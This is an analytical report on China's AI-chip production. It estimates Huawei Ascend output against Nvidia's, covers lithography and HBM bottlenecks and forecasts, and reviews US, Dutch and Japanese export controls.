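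The deliveries are still good news for China because they weaken one reason for expecting a later date. Three leading chipmakers now have a Chinese immersion machine to test or expect one soon, and the AI Futures Project had said that SMIC's adoption of such machines would be stronger evidence than any announcement from SMEE. The forecast would be wrong if a factory made 7 nm chips in large numbers before 2032, using Chinese machines to print the immersion layers. The forecasters did not specify how many wafers count as "large-scale", which leaves some room for argument. A threshold of 10,000 wafers a month would make the forecast easier to score.

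### What other forecasters are predicting

Published forecasts for Chinese lithography run from 2027 to 2044, partly because they answer different questions. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports a forecast made by analysts at the bank UBS in September 2026. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) gives the opinion of Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) and Metaculus' *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (2023) each come from a forecasting platform that combines the predictions of many volunteers.

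| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Chinese immersion machines in large-scale 7 nm production | 2032–2038 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion machines, with no node given | 2028–2031 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines | By 2030 |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | A Chinese immersion machine in volume production, with no node given | 80% before 2028 |
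| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Chinese EUV machines in large-scale 5 nm production | 2037–2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | A viable Chinese EUV machine | Unlikely within a decade |
| Ahn, April 2026 | A Chinese EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely within a decade |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines | By 2030 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, November 2024 | Chinese EUV machines that process at least 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 |
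| Metaculus, September 2025 | A Chinese factory using EUV in volume production | 90% before 2033 |

The four DUV forecasts are compatible. Chinese machines could be in volume production at 28 nm by the end of 2027, come off the assembly line in large numbers by 2030, and reach large-scale 7 nm production in 2033. UBS's forecast is slightly ambiguous because "high-volume production" could mean making the machines or using them. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* takes it to mean both.

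UBS based its view of EUV on patents for light sources and lasers. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that the analysts found China about where ASML stood 15 years before it mass-produced EUV machines. At ASML's pace, China would mass-produce them in 2041, which falls within the AI Futures Project's range. The two forecasts are useful checks on each other because UBS used patents and the AI Futures Project used machines, although both assume that ASML's pace is relevant. Patents are an incomplete measure because they show little about whether a machine works reliably and nothing about what a company keeps secret.

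Patel's EUV forecast could come true with very little further progress. "Pre-commercial" could describe any of ASML's EUV machines from 2006 to 2019, and the AI Futures Project already considers the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to the earliest of them. The forecast is much bolder if Patel had something like ASML's 2017 model in mind.

In 2024 Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If he meant in lithography machines, he was placing China where ASML had been between 2009 and 2014. That would be a smaller gap than the AI Futures Project's estimate of 17 to 19 years, though headlines presented his view as pessimistic about China.

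Metaculus's 90% for EUV looks like the real outlier, but it is the probability that a Chinese factory will use any EUV machine, including one from ASML if export controls ended. Metaculus also asked when China would manufacture EUV equipment, and its forecasters' median answer was June 2027. The AI Futures Project points out that a single prototype might satisfy that question, many years before any machine is ready for a factory.

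### How earlier predictions have fared

The Chinese government's targets provide the longest record. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists the lithography goals in the technical roadmap for "Made in China 2025". Chinese companies were to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, produce an immersion DUV machine before 2025 and produce an EUV machine before 2030. China badly missed the first target, since SMEE's sales at 90 nm have been negligible. It missed the immersion target by about a year and a half, if Aishengna's first machines count. Official targets have been too optimistic, but the record is too short to estimate by how much.

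Rumours about China's progress have been even less reliable. Chinese media claimed in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source ever confirmed this. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn recalls the excitement a few years earlier over a Chinese 193 nm machine and says he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University suggests that one reason for such announcements is that publicity helps state-backed projects attract funding.

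The best test of forecasters comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In late 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) asked whether, before 2026, a Chinese organisation would produce immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour, roughly half the speed of ASML's NXT:2100i. Research and demonstration machines did not count. The crowd gave this a 37% chance. It almost certainly didn't happen, since SMIC was still testing Yuliangsheng's prototype at the end of 2025.

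RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared the crowd with a panel of experts who used the Delphi method, in which participants make estimates, discuss their reasons and revise. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the same name, the experts were slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had. But only the DUV question had passed its deadline when the study came out in May 2026, and one question is far too little evidence to show that expert panels are better in general.

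The crowd's 45% probability of Chinese EUV before 2030 now looks much too high. ASML reached 125 wafers an hour in 2018, so with a lag of 17 to 19 years, China would reach that rate between 2035 and 2037. The forecasters, though, gave their estimate before anyone had reported on the Shenzhen prototype or its reliance on salvaged parts. Crowds on the same platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, have done better with narrower questions. In 2022, for example, participants gave only a 3% chance that SMEE would list a new lithography machine on its website that year, and it didn't.

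The next deadline is the end of 2027, when Metaculus's immersion question closes. Its forecasters raised their estimate from 68% in October 2024 to 80% in September 2025, around the time that SMIC's tests became public. They could be right even if the Chinese machines never get beyond 28 nm. Better evidence for the 7 nm forecast will be whether SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT order more machines after using the first five, and whether they use the machines for the layers that are hardest to align.

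## Counting finished accelerators

Better lithography will let SMIC make more logic dies, but Huawei can't turn them into accelerators without memory and packaging. Whichever of the three runs out first limits the total:

finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (logic dies / dies per package), (HBM stacks / stacks per package) and (packages the factories can assemble)

Suppose that in one year Huawei has 4 million working logic dies, 4.8 million stacks of HBM and the capacity to assemble 1.5 million packages. An Ascend 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, takes two dies and four stacks. Huawei has enough logic dies for 2 million of them but enough HBM for only 1.2 million. If 80% of the assembled packages work, it finishes 960,000 accelerators. Doubling SMIC's output of logic dies would not increase that total, while 10% more HBM would add 96,000.

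Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both think HBM is the scarce input in 2026. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026), however, lists advanced logic and packaging as severely constrained along with HBM, and Liang and Li count 15 chipmakers competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity. Huawei probably has enough logic, since even at a 10% yield a million Ascend 950s would take only about a quarter of SMIC's expected advanced capacity for 2026. Smaller firms with less claim on that capacity may well be short of logic.

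Prices also suggest that memory is limiting production. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei raised its quoted price for a 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), as HBM costs rose sharply. According to Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), Huawei has since asked some customers to find their own HBM. It would have little reason to do this if SMIC were holding up production.

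### Why HBM is hard to make

CXMT, China's main memory maker, is already good at making ordinary DRAM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces its technology to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents, and its leaders have said they obtained 2.8 terabytes of technical documents. It also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies and knew which of the old design choices to keep. The city of Hefei covered years of losses until CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, nine years after its founding.

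HBM is much harder to make. Its DRAM dies are larger than ordinary ones and must meet stricter requirements, so fewer of them work. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through each die, fills them with copper to carry signals between layers, and grinds the wafer down to about 50 microns. It then bonds eight or more dies into a stack. The thin dies can crack or warp, and a single bad connection may ruin the stack.

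Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's dies for HBM3, an older generation, pass their tests, and that 70% of eight-die stacks survive assembly. Together these give an overall yield of about 25%. If every layer has the same chance of success, that chance is about 96%, and only 59% of twelve-die stacks would survive. The overall yield would then be about 20%, and probably lower, since taller stacks are harder to bond.

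CXMT also has a financial reason to avoid HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and during the current memory shortage it earns a much better margin. At the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafer starts for HBM, and it didn't mention HBM in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 100,000 wafer starts a month for HBM by the end of 2028, partly because they assume that the government will push for it. Unlike SMIC, which is short of equipment, CXMT has plenty of wafers but has to give up profit to use them for HBM.

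In October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT would soon start producing HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) says production would start within two months, with a yield of 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One source said that CXMT's samples performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Wang and colleagues estimated about the same yield in June for HBM3, which is easier to make, so CXMT has probably improved. But in late November, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume.

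### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up its sources of memory. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak arithmetic speed. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, and Epoch AI's total implies a rate of about 0.8 for the older Ascend 910C. The last column of the table uses these two rates.

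| Source of memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average six to seven times as powerful, so its total computing power is about 26 times Huawei's. Foreign HBM accounts for 43% of Huawei's computing power in this estimate, and Chinese HBM for 14%.

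The four numbers are not equally reliable. The 750,000 is Huawei's reported target for the 950PR, not an Epoch AI calculation from memory supply. Huawei describes the chip's memory as its own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT makes in large quantities. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic to be HBM. The 950PR also has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. That matters less for processing a user's prompt, which Huawei designed the 950PR to do, than for generating the answer, which requires reading the model's weights repeatedly.

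For the 910C, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM that Chinese firms had bought by the end of 2024 and assumes that 80%, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs because Huawei's use of smuggled HBM in 2025 would have left enough extra stacks in the stockpile to make them.

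The estimate for Chinese HBM comes from CXMT's wafer starts. CXMT was expected to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, so its average for 2026 is well below 30,000 a month. Epoch AI allows five months from wafer start to finished accelerator, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's output and all of XMC's. If no Chinese company had HBM in volume by late November, 240,000 chips is probably too high for 2026, and some of those chips will be finished in 2027 instead.

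The estimate for newly smuggled HBM is the weakest. Epoch AI looked for unusual revenue jumps at two distributors that analysts suspect of smuggling, then converted the extra revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte. Stan cites a Shenzhen broker who puts the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. For a stack of 24 or 36 GB, that is $110–170 per gigabyte. A distributor would presumably charge less than a street broker, but if prices rose nearly that much, the same revenue would represent far less memory. Smugglers also attach HBM to worthless processors to get it through customs, and many stacks crack or warp when workshops remove them.

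### How much of the earlier output was foreign

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Other counts support the 2025 figure. Epoch AI puts it at 800,000, and *华为“韬定律”新进展* (Tencent Technology, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted 812,000 cards shipped in China. A forecaster who took this 59% growth as a measure of China's industrial progress would expect Huawei to ship about 1.3 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027.

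But Huawei built most of these chips from foreign parts that it can't easily replace. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that Huawei got around sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. Every 910B and 910C that the American government, TechInsights and others had examined contained TSMC dies. SMIC also made Ascend dies in 2024 and 2025, but the 2.9 million dies that Huawei received from TSMC would have been enough for all its Ascends in those years, even if a fifth of packages failed.

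The memory was almost entirely foreign. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million stacks, including 7 million in December 2024, after the United States announced restrictions on HBM but before they took full effect. Sales figures for 2025 therefore reflect Huawei's stockpile more than China's production capacity.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are a better measure of domestic ability in 2026. Their combined computing power is about 0.5% of Nvidia's. Adding the 950PR, assuming its memory is Chinese, raises the share to about 2%, although those chips suit fewer tasks.

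The 950PR also shows how a forecast based on one bottleneck can go wrong. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make a million Ascends in 2026. It considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei was already preparing the 950PR, which uses slower memory, and that chip makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate.

### Which assumptions matter most

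The table changes one of Epoch AI's assumptions at a time and recalculates the result.

| Assumption | Epoch AI's value | Alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the HBM stockpile | 80% | 70% | 910Cs in 2026 fall from 430,000 to 300,000 |
| Memory in each 950DT | 96 GB | 144 GB | 950DTs with Chinese HBM fall from 240,000 to 160,000 |
| Timing of CXMT's expansion | Gradual growth and a five-month delay | Full rate all year, no delay | 950DTs with Chinese HBM rise from 240,000 to 960,000 |
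| Memory in each Nvidia Rubin Ultra, 2028 | 256 GB | 1,024 GB | Nvidia's lead over Huawei's output from Chinese HBM falls from about 100 times to about 25 |

Timing has the largest effect on the 2026 total. Multiplying CXMT's year-end monthly capacity by twelve will overstate the year's output fourfold, and the same mistake is easy to make with any fast-growing factory.

Huawei's share of the stockpile is the easiest assumption to challenge. Epoch AI chose 80% to match Huawei's share of the computing power that Chinese designers produce. But Huawei shipped only 49% of the cards sold by Chinese firms in 2025, according to IDC. Both figures can be right because Huawei's chips are more powerful than most of its rivals' and need more memory, but a share somewhat below 80% is plausible. If the share were much below 60%, Huawei would have run out of HBM before making the chips it sold.

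Other estimates for 2026 only partly support Epoch AI's. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, which matches Epoch AI's total, but half of Epoch AI's total is itself a Huawei target. SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Three quarters of that memory would be 24–29 million GB, close to the 23 million GB in Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs. But Epoch AI takes its CXMT wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates are not independent.

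Bloomberg's independent figures are much lower. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 accelerators, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. But the same report implies Huawei made only about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, while SemiAnalysis counted 653,000. IDC's total for that year fits SemiAnalysis much better, so Bloomberg's sources may have left something out in both years.

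### How the bottleneck changes by 2028

For later years, Epoch AI assumes the stockpile is gone and estimates what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. Its gap for 2026 is therefore about 200 times here, rather than 26.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |
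| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. China closes most of the gap in memory as CXMT converts more wafers to HBM and its yields improve. But Nvidia gets more computing power out of each gigabyte, so Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's only doubles. In 2028, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

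Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows because its chips are getting faster and because it may give each one less memory, since HBM is scarce for everyone. Epoch AI expects the Rubin Ultra of 2028 to have 38 petaflops at 4-bit precision and 256 GB, or about 0.15 petaflops per gigabyte. Huawei's Ascend 960 should have about 0.014. Early reports put the Rubin Ultra's memory at a terabyte. If Nvidia went back to that design, its HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, so the 256 GB assumption has a large effect on the gap.

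Huawei could also pair each gigabyte of memory with more logic, but it would then need more dies from SMIC, and logic might become the scarce input. Packaging could become the limit too. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028 with four times the performance of the 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only about 20%, so Huawei will probably have to fit more dies into each package. If each logic die and memory stack had a 97% chance of surviving assembly, a package with two dies and four stacks would succeed 83% of the time, and one with four dies and eight stacks only 69%. Each failure of the larger package would also waste twice as many parts.

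Smuggling more HBM would raise Huawei's output but leave it far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, Huawei would still produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte and $300 billion or more at the Shenzhen broker's price.

Epoch AI also makes a rough estimate for 2030, optimistically assuming that China will by then start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, fewer than Nvidia's 23 million in 2026. Even in this scenario, Huawei would be more than four years behind in total computing power.

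### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for weak chips mainly by connecting more of them. In 2025 Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, described the company's mission as building computing power within the limits of the process nodes available in China (Converge Digest, *Huawei Unveils Next-Gen Ascend Chips, SuperPoDs, and UnifiedBus Interconnect*, 2025). Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend chips over a fast network, while Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack. Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD can link 8,192.

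A full Huawei SuperPoD has about 16 exaflops (16,000 petaflops) of computing power at 4-bit precision. A rack of 72 Rubin chips has 2.5 exaflops, so the SuperPoD is more than six times as powerful, but it needs 114 times as many chips. All the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. Linking chips can reduce the time they spend waiting for data, but it doesn't add computing power.

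The networks also work differently. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at once, whichever chips they are sending it to. Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in a SuperPoD, and data going between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second for each chip, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 terabyte per second in each direction. A chip can send data into the network at that rate, but a distant chip may receive it more slowly.

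Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts across many chips gives the model more memory, and the messages between chips are small. But Huawei's software, which is less mature than Nvidia's, has to keep most of the traffic local. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia chips after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run.

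Large systems also need a lot of optical equipment, which uses power and breaks down. 董静 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, reports Huawei's claim that the Atlas 960 SuperPoD will replace 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger ones, use over 550 kilowatts less power and run twice as long without a fault. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast data moves across a whole SuperPoD.

Announcements about these systems are a poor guide to chip production because the systems vary so much in size. In September 2026 Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs. If each had 8,192 chips, they would contain over 8 million Ascends, several times as many as Huawei has ever made, so most must be much smaller. A thousand CloudMatrix systems, with 384 chips each, would contain 384,000.

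### Stacking logic

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, the stacking method it already uses in the Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip. LogicFolding splits a block of logic between two stacked dies, so signals can travel a short distance to the other layer instead of crossing the die on long wires. The solder bumps used in HBM are too large and too far apart for this, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads directly.

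TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports Huawei's claim of a 41% improvement in power efficiency. Huawei measured the new chip at 0.9 volts and 2.5 GHz and the old one at 1.1 volts and 2.75 GHz, and says the two performed equally well. Since a chip's switching power rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, the lower settings alone would cut switching power by 39%. Folding may be what allows the chip to run at those settings, but it can't deliver the full saving while running at the higher top speed Huawei also advertises.

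An accelerator is much harder to fold than a phone chip because it gives off hundreds of watts instead of about 10, and its dies are larger. If Huawei bonds whole wafers together, it can't choose to pair good dies with other good dies. Before any bonding failures, a phone die with a 70% yield would give 49% working pairs, while a 400 mm² die with a 35% yield would give 12%.

Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid this loss, but sources disagree on whether Huawei can obtain the machines needed to do this. B. W. Yang, a Taiwanese professor quoted by TechSoda, says that the machines are under strict export controls and that this is why Huawei chose to bond whole wafers. Epoch AI lists the machines as uncontrolled. It also notes that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, which is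 hard to reconcile with a strict ban.

LogicFolding makes sense for a company that has more logic than memory, because it uses extra logic wafers to get more computing power into each package. But Huawei doesn't plan to use it in an Ascend until the 990 in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack logic made on TSMC's much denser A16 process. By Epoch AI's figures, two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of package. Two layers of SMIC's N+4 would hold about 274 million two years later.

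### Bringing the Ascend 960DT forward

In September 2026 Huawei said it would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports a third-quarter launch for its companion, the 960PR. Huawei says both will double the performance of the 950. The 960DT should therefore roughly match the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, more than four years after the H100 began shipping.

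The change substantially affects comparisons of individual chips. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, which is the ratio between Rubin and the Ascend 950. Rubin's lead over the 960DT is just under 9 times, so Huawei would still fall further behind, but by much less.

The earlier launch may not increase total computing power. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the new chip with 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT. A given supply of HBM is enough for a third as many 960DTs, and since each is twice as fast, their combined computing power would be a third lower. Combined computing power would be the same as with the 144 GB version.

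In *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the Chinese economist Liu Gang warns that innovative chip design "is not enough if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up". Huawei seems to have the same problem with memory. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, which neither company is allowed to sell to China. At the Shenzhen broker's price, the memory for one chip would cost at least $32,000, not much less than Huawei was charging for an entire 950DT card in September.

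## Choosing which step to restrict

The rule that stops Samsung and SK Hynix from selling HBM to China dates from December 2024. It is one of a series of controls that began with a single lithography machine and now covers chips, memory, equipment and some kinds of work. Each control affects a different part of the estimate, and some restrict steps that aren't holding China back.

### The rules so far

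The American, Japanese and Dutch governments can together restrict most sales of chipmaking equipment. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimates that five companies sell 80–85% of the world's supply. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, Tokyo Electron is Japanese and ASML is Dutch.

The table gives the main changes in order. The Entity List is the American government's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

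| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocks ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China |
| December 2020 | United States | Puts SMIC on the Entity List |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and bars Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories without a licence |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
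| October 2023 | United States | Tightens the limits on AI chips, and requires licences for ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i if they are going to advanced factories |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Stops sales to China of the NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricts HBM, lists more Chinese firms and claims authority over many foreign-made tools |
| January 2025 | United States | Makes foundries presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless an approved company designed or packaged it |
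| September 2025 | United States | Extends each listing to companies that the listed firm owns at least half of |
| November 2026 | United States | Restricts remote access to advanced chips |

American rules treat logic chips as advanced at 16/14 nm or below, and DRAM at roughly 18 nm or below. Some controls apply to all of China, covering EUV, the newer immersion machines and more than three dozen other tools needed only for advanced production. For most other equipment, including the NXT:1980i, the seller needs a licence only if the buyer is a listed firm or an advanced factory.

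The December 2024 rule lets Washington control a foreign-made tool if it contains a chip made with American technology, as almost any complex tool does. But it exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own country-wide rules. Washington issued a rule on subsidiaries in September 2025 but suspended it within weeks as part of a trade truce with China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a newsletter article from 2026, says the Trump administration has made no substantive change to the equipment controls since December 2024.

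### Rules for firms and rules for a country

In October 2025 the Select Committee published sales figures it had received from the five toolmakers. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the toolmakers' combined revenue. About $5 billion of that came from firms already on an American restricted list when they bought. Washington listed many other customers later. For four of the five toolmakers, firms listed by February 2025 accounted for 45% of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

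Rules for named firms do work on the sellers they bind. The three American toolmakers' sales to firms already on a list fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Most of the American rules don't bind ASML, which sold such firms $2.98 billion of equipment in 2024, or Tokyo Electron, which sold them $1.23 billion. These sales more than tripled as a share of the two companies' worldwide revenue in two years.

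A listing also stops working if another firm can buy the tools instead. The share of Lam Research's Chinese revenue that came from firms already on a list fell from 29% in 2023 to 7% in 2024, while the share from firms that Washington had not yet listed, but would list by February 2025, rose from 10% to 52%. Three of the largest new buyers across the industry were SwaySure, PST and SiEn, which the committee links to Huawei. Washington didn't list them until December 2024, by which time they were among the top Chinese customers of all five toolmakers.

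ASML's immersion machines give the clearest comparison, because a country-wide rule and a firm-level rule applied to similar products in the same year. After the Netherlands stopped sales of the newest models to all of China, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. Only advanced factories needed a licence to buy the NXT:1980i, which can also make 7 nm chips, and Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Some of those orders probably replaced the newer machines, and some buyers were surely stocking up in case the rules tightened. Even so, China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, so the firm-level rule did not limit the total.

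A listing also does not ban all sales. When the US government listed SMIC in 2020, it told officials to refuse licences by default only for equipment "uniquely required" for 10 nm and below. From 2021 to 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110, refused 22, and returned the rest or left them undecided. The committee thinks the approved sales were probably for older processes, but older and newer production lines use many of the same types of machine.

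Country-wide rules also stop sales to factories making chips for cars and washing machines, which raises costs for toolmakers and, eventually, for everyone who buys those chips. They usually need exemptions for foreign-owned factories in China, too. But they change how many machines China has, whereas rules for named firms change who owns them. SMIC is now licensing its process to Hua Hong, so the number of machines in the country matters more to a forecaster than which firm owns them.

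The committee credits the existing controls with "some success" and says that China's advanced logic capacity has grown only a little since 2020. That is hard to accept given SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. The committee also cites a US government assessment that Chinese factories were making no more than 200,000 Ascend chips for Huawei in 2025. Huawei shipped about four times as many, but most of its dies came from TSMC, so the two figures may not conflict.

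### What each control changes

A control reduces the number of finished accelerators only if it restricts the scarcest input or makes another input even scarcer. Other controls may slow improvements in yield, learning or the development of Chinese chipmaking machines, which affects later production.

| Control | What it changes in the estimate | How soon | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete machines | Wafer capacity, and yield if it covers the more accurate models | Years, once the stockpile is in full use | Unlisted buyers |
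| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | The date when domestic machines work | Years | Second-hand parts and intermediaries |
| Servicing | The number and accuracy of the machines China already has | Months to years | Local engineers and unofficial parts |
| HBM | Finished accelerators | Within a year of the stockpile running out | Smuggling |
| Foundry services | The supply of logic dies | Months | Front companies |
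| Skilled people | The speed of learning | Years | Job changes that nobody can easily police |

HBM is the scarcest input in 2026, so restricting it has the most direct effect. Once Huawei uses up the foreign memory it bought before the restrictions took effect, it will have only Chinese production and whatever it can smuggle. The control costs exporters little during a memory shortage, because they can sell the same stacks elsewhere. The control will become less useful as CXMT improves, unless exporters also restrict the tools for making HBM, such as those that etch and fill the vertical holes through each die.

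Withholding **foundry services** also costs little while TSMC has plenty of other customers. But a foundry may not know who its customer really is, as happened when dies reached Huawei through Sophgo. The January 2025 rule addresses this by requiring the foundry to check the chip as well as the customer's name. If the control failed again, Huawei would gain less than it did in 2024, because it now lacks the memory to go with extra dies. Smaller designers competing for capacity at SMIC would gain more.

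The effect of a ban on selling **complete machines** depends heavily on the machine. The EUV ban largely determines whether SMIC can move beyond the density of TSMC's 5 nm process at a reasonable cost. Restricting the newest immersion machines reduces SMIC's alignment accuracy somewhat, and therefore its yield. Banning all immersion machines would limit how far Chinese logic and memory could expand together over the next several years, but it would have little effect on SMIC's present output, because its advanced lines need only about 36 of the roughly 270 suitable machines in China.

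Restricting **servicing** could work much faster because it affects machines that China already depends on, but estimates of the effect vary widely. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the tools to stop working within a year. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years". ChinaTalk doubts that factories would stop completely. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, often through subcontractors, and those engineers would still be there after their employers left. Parts would be harder to replace than the engineers. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might supply light sources for the immersion machines, but nobody knows how well they would work.

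The other toolmakers provide some evidence on this. American companies have been barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories since October 2022, except under licence. SMIC's advanced output has grown considerably since then, so losing their support clearly didn't stop the etching, deposition and inspection machines. Some of that work may have passed to Tokyo Electron or continued under licences, and lithography machines are harder to keep accurate, so ending their servicing could still have a large effect. But the comparison makes the prediction of a shutdown within a year look doubtful.

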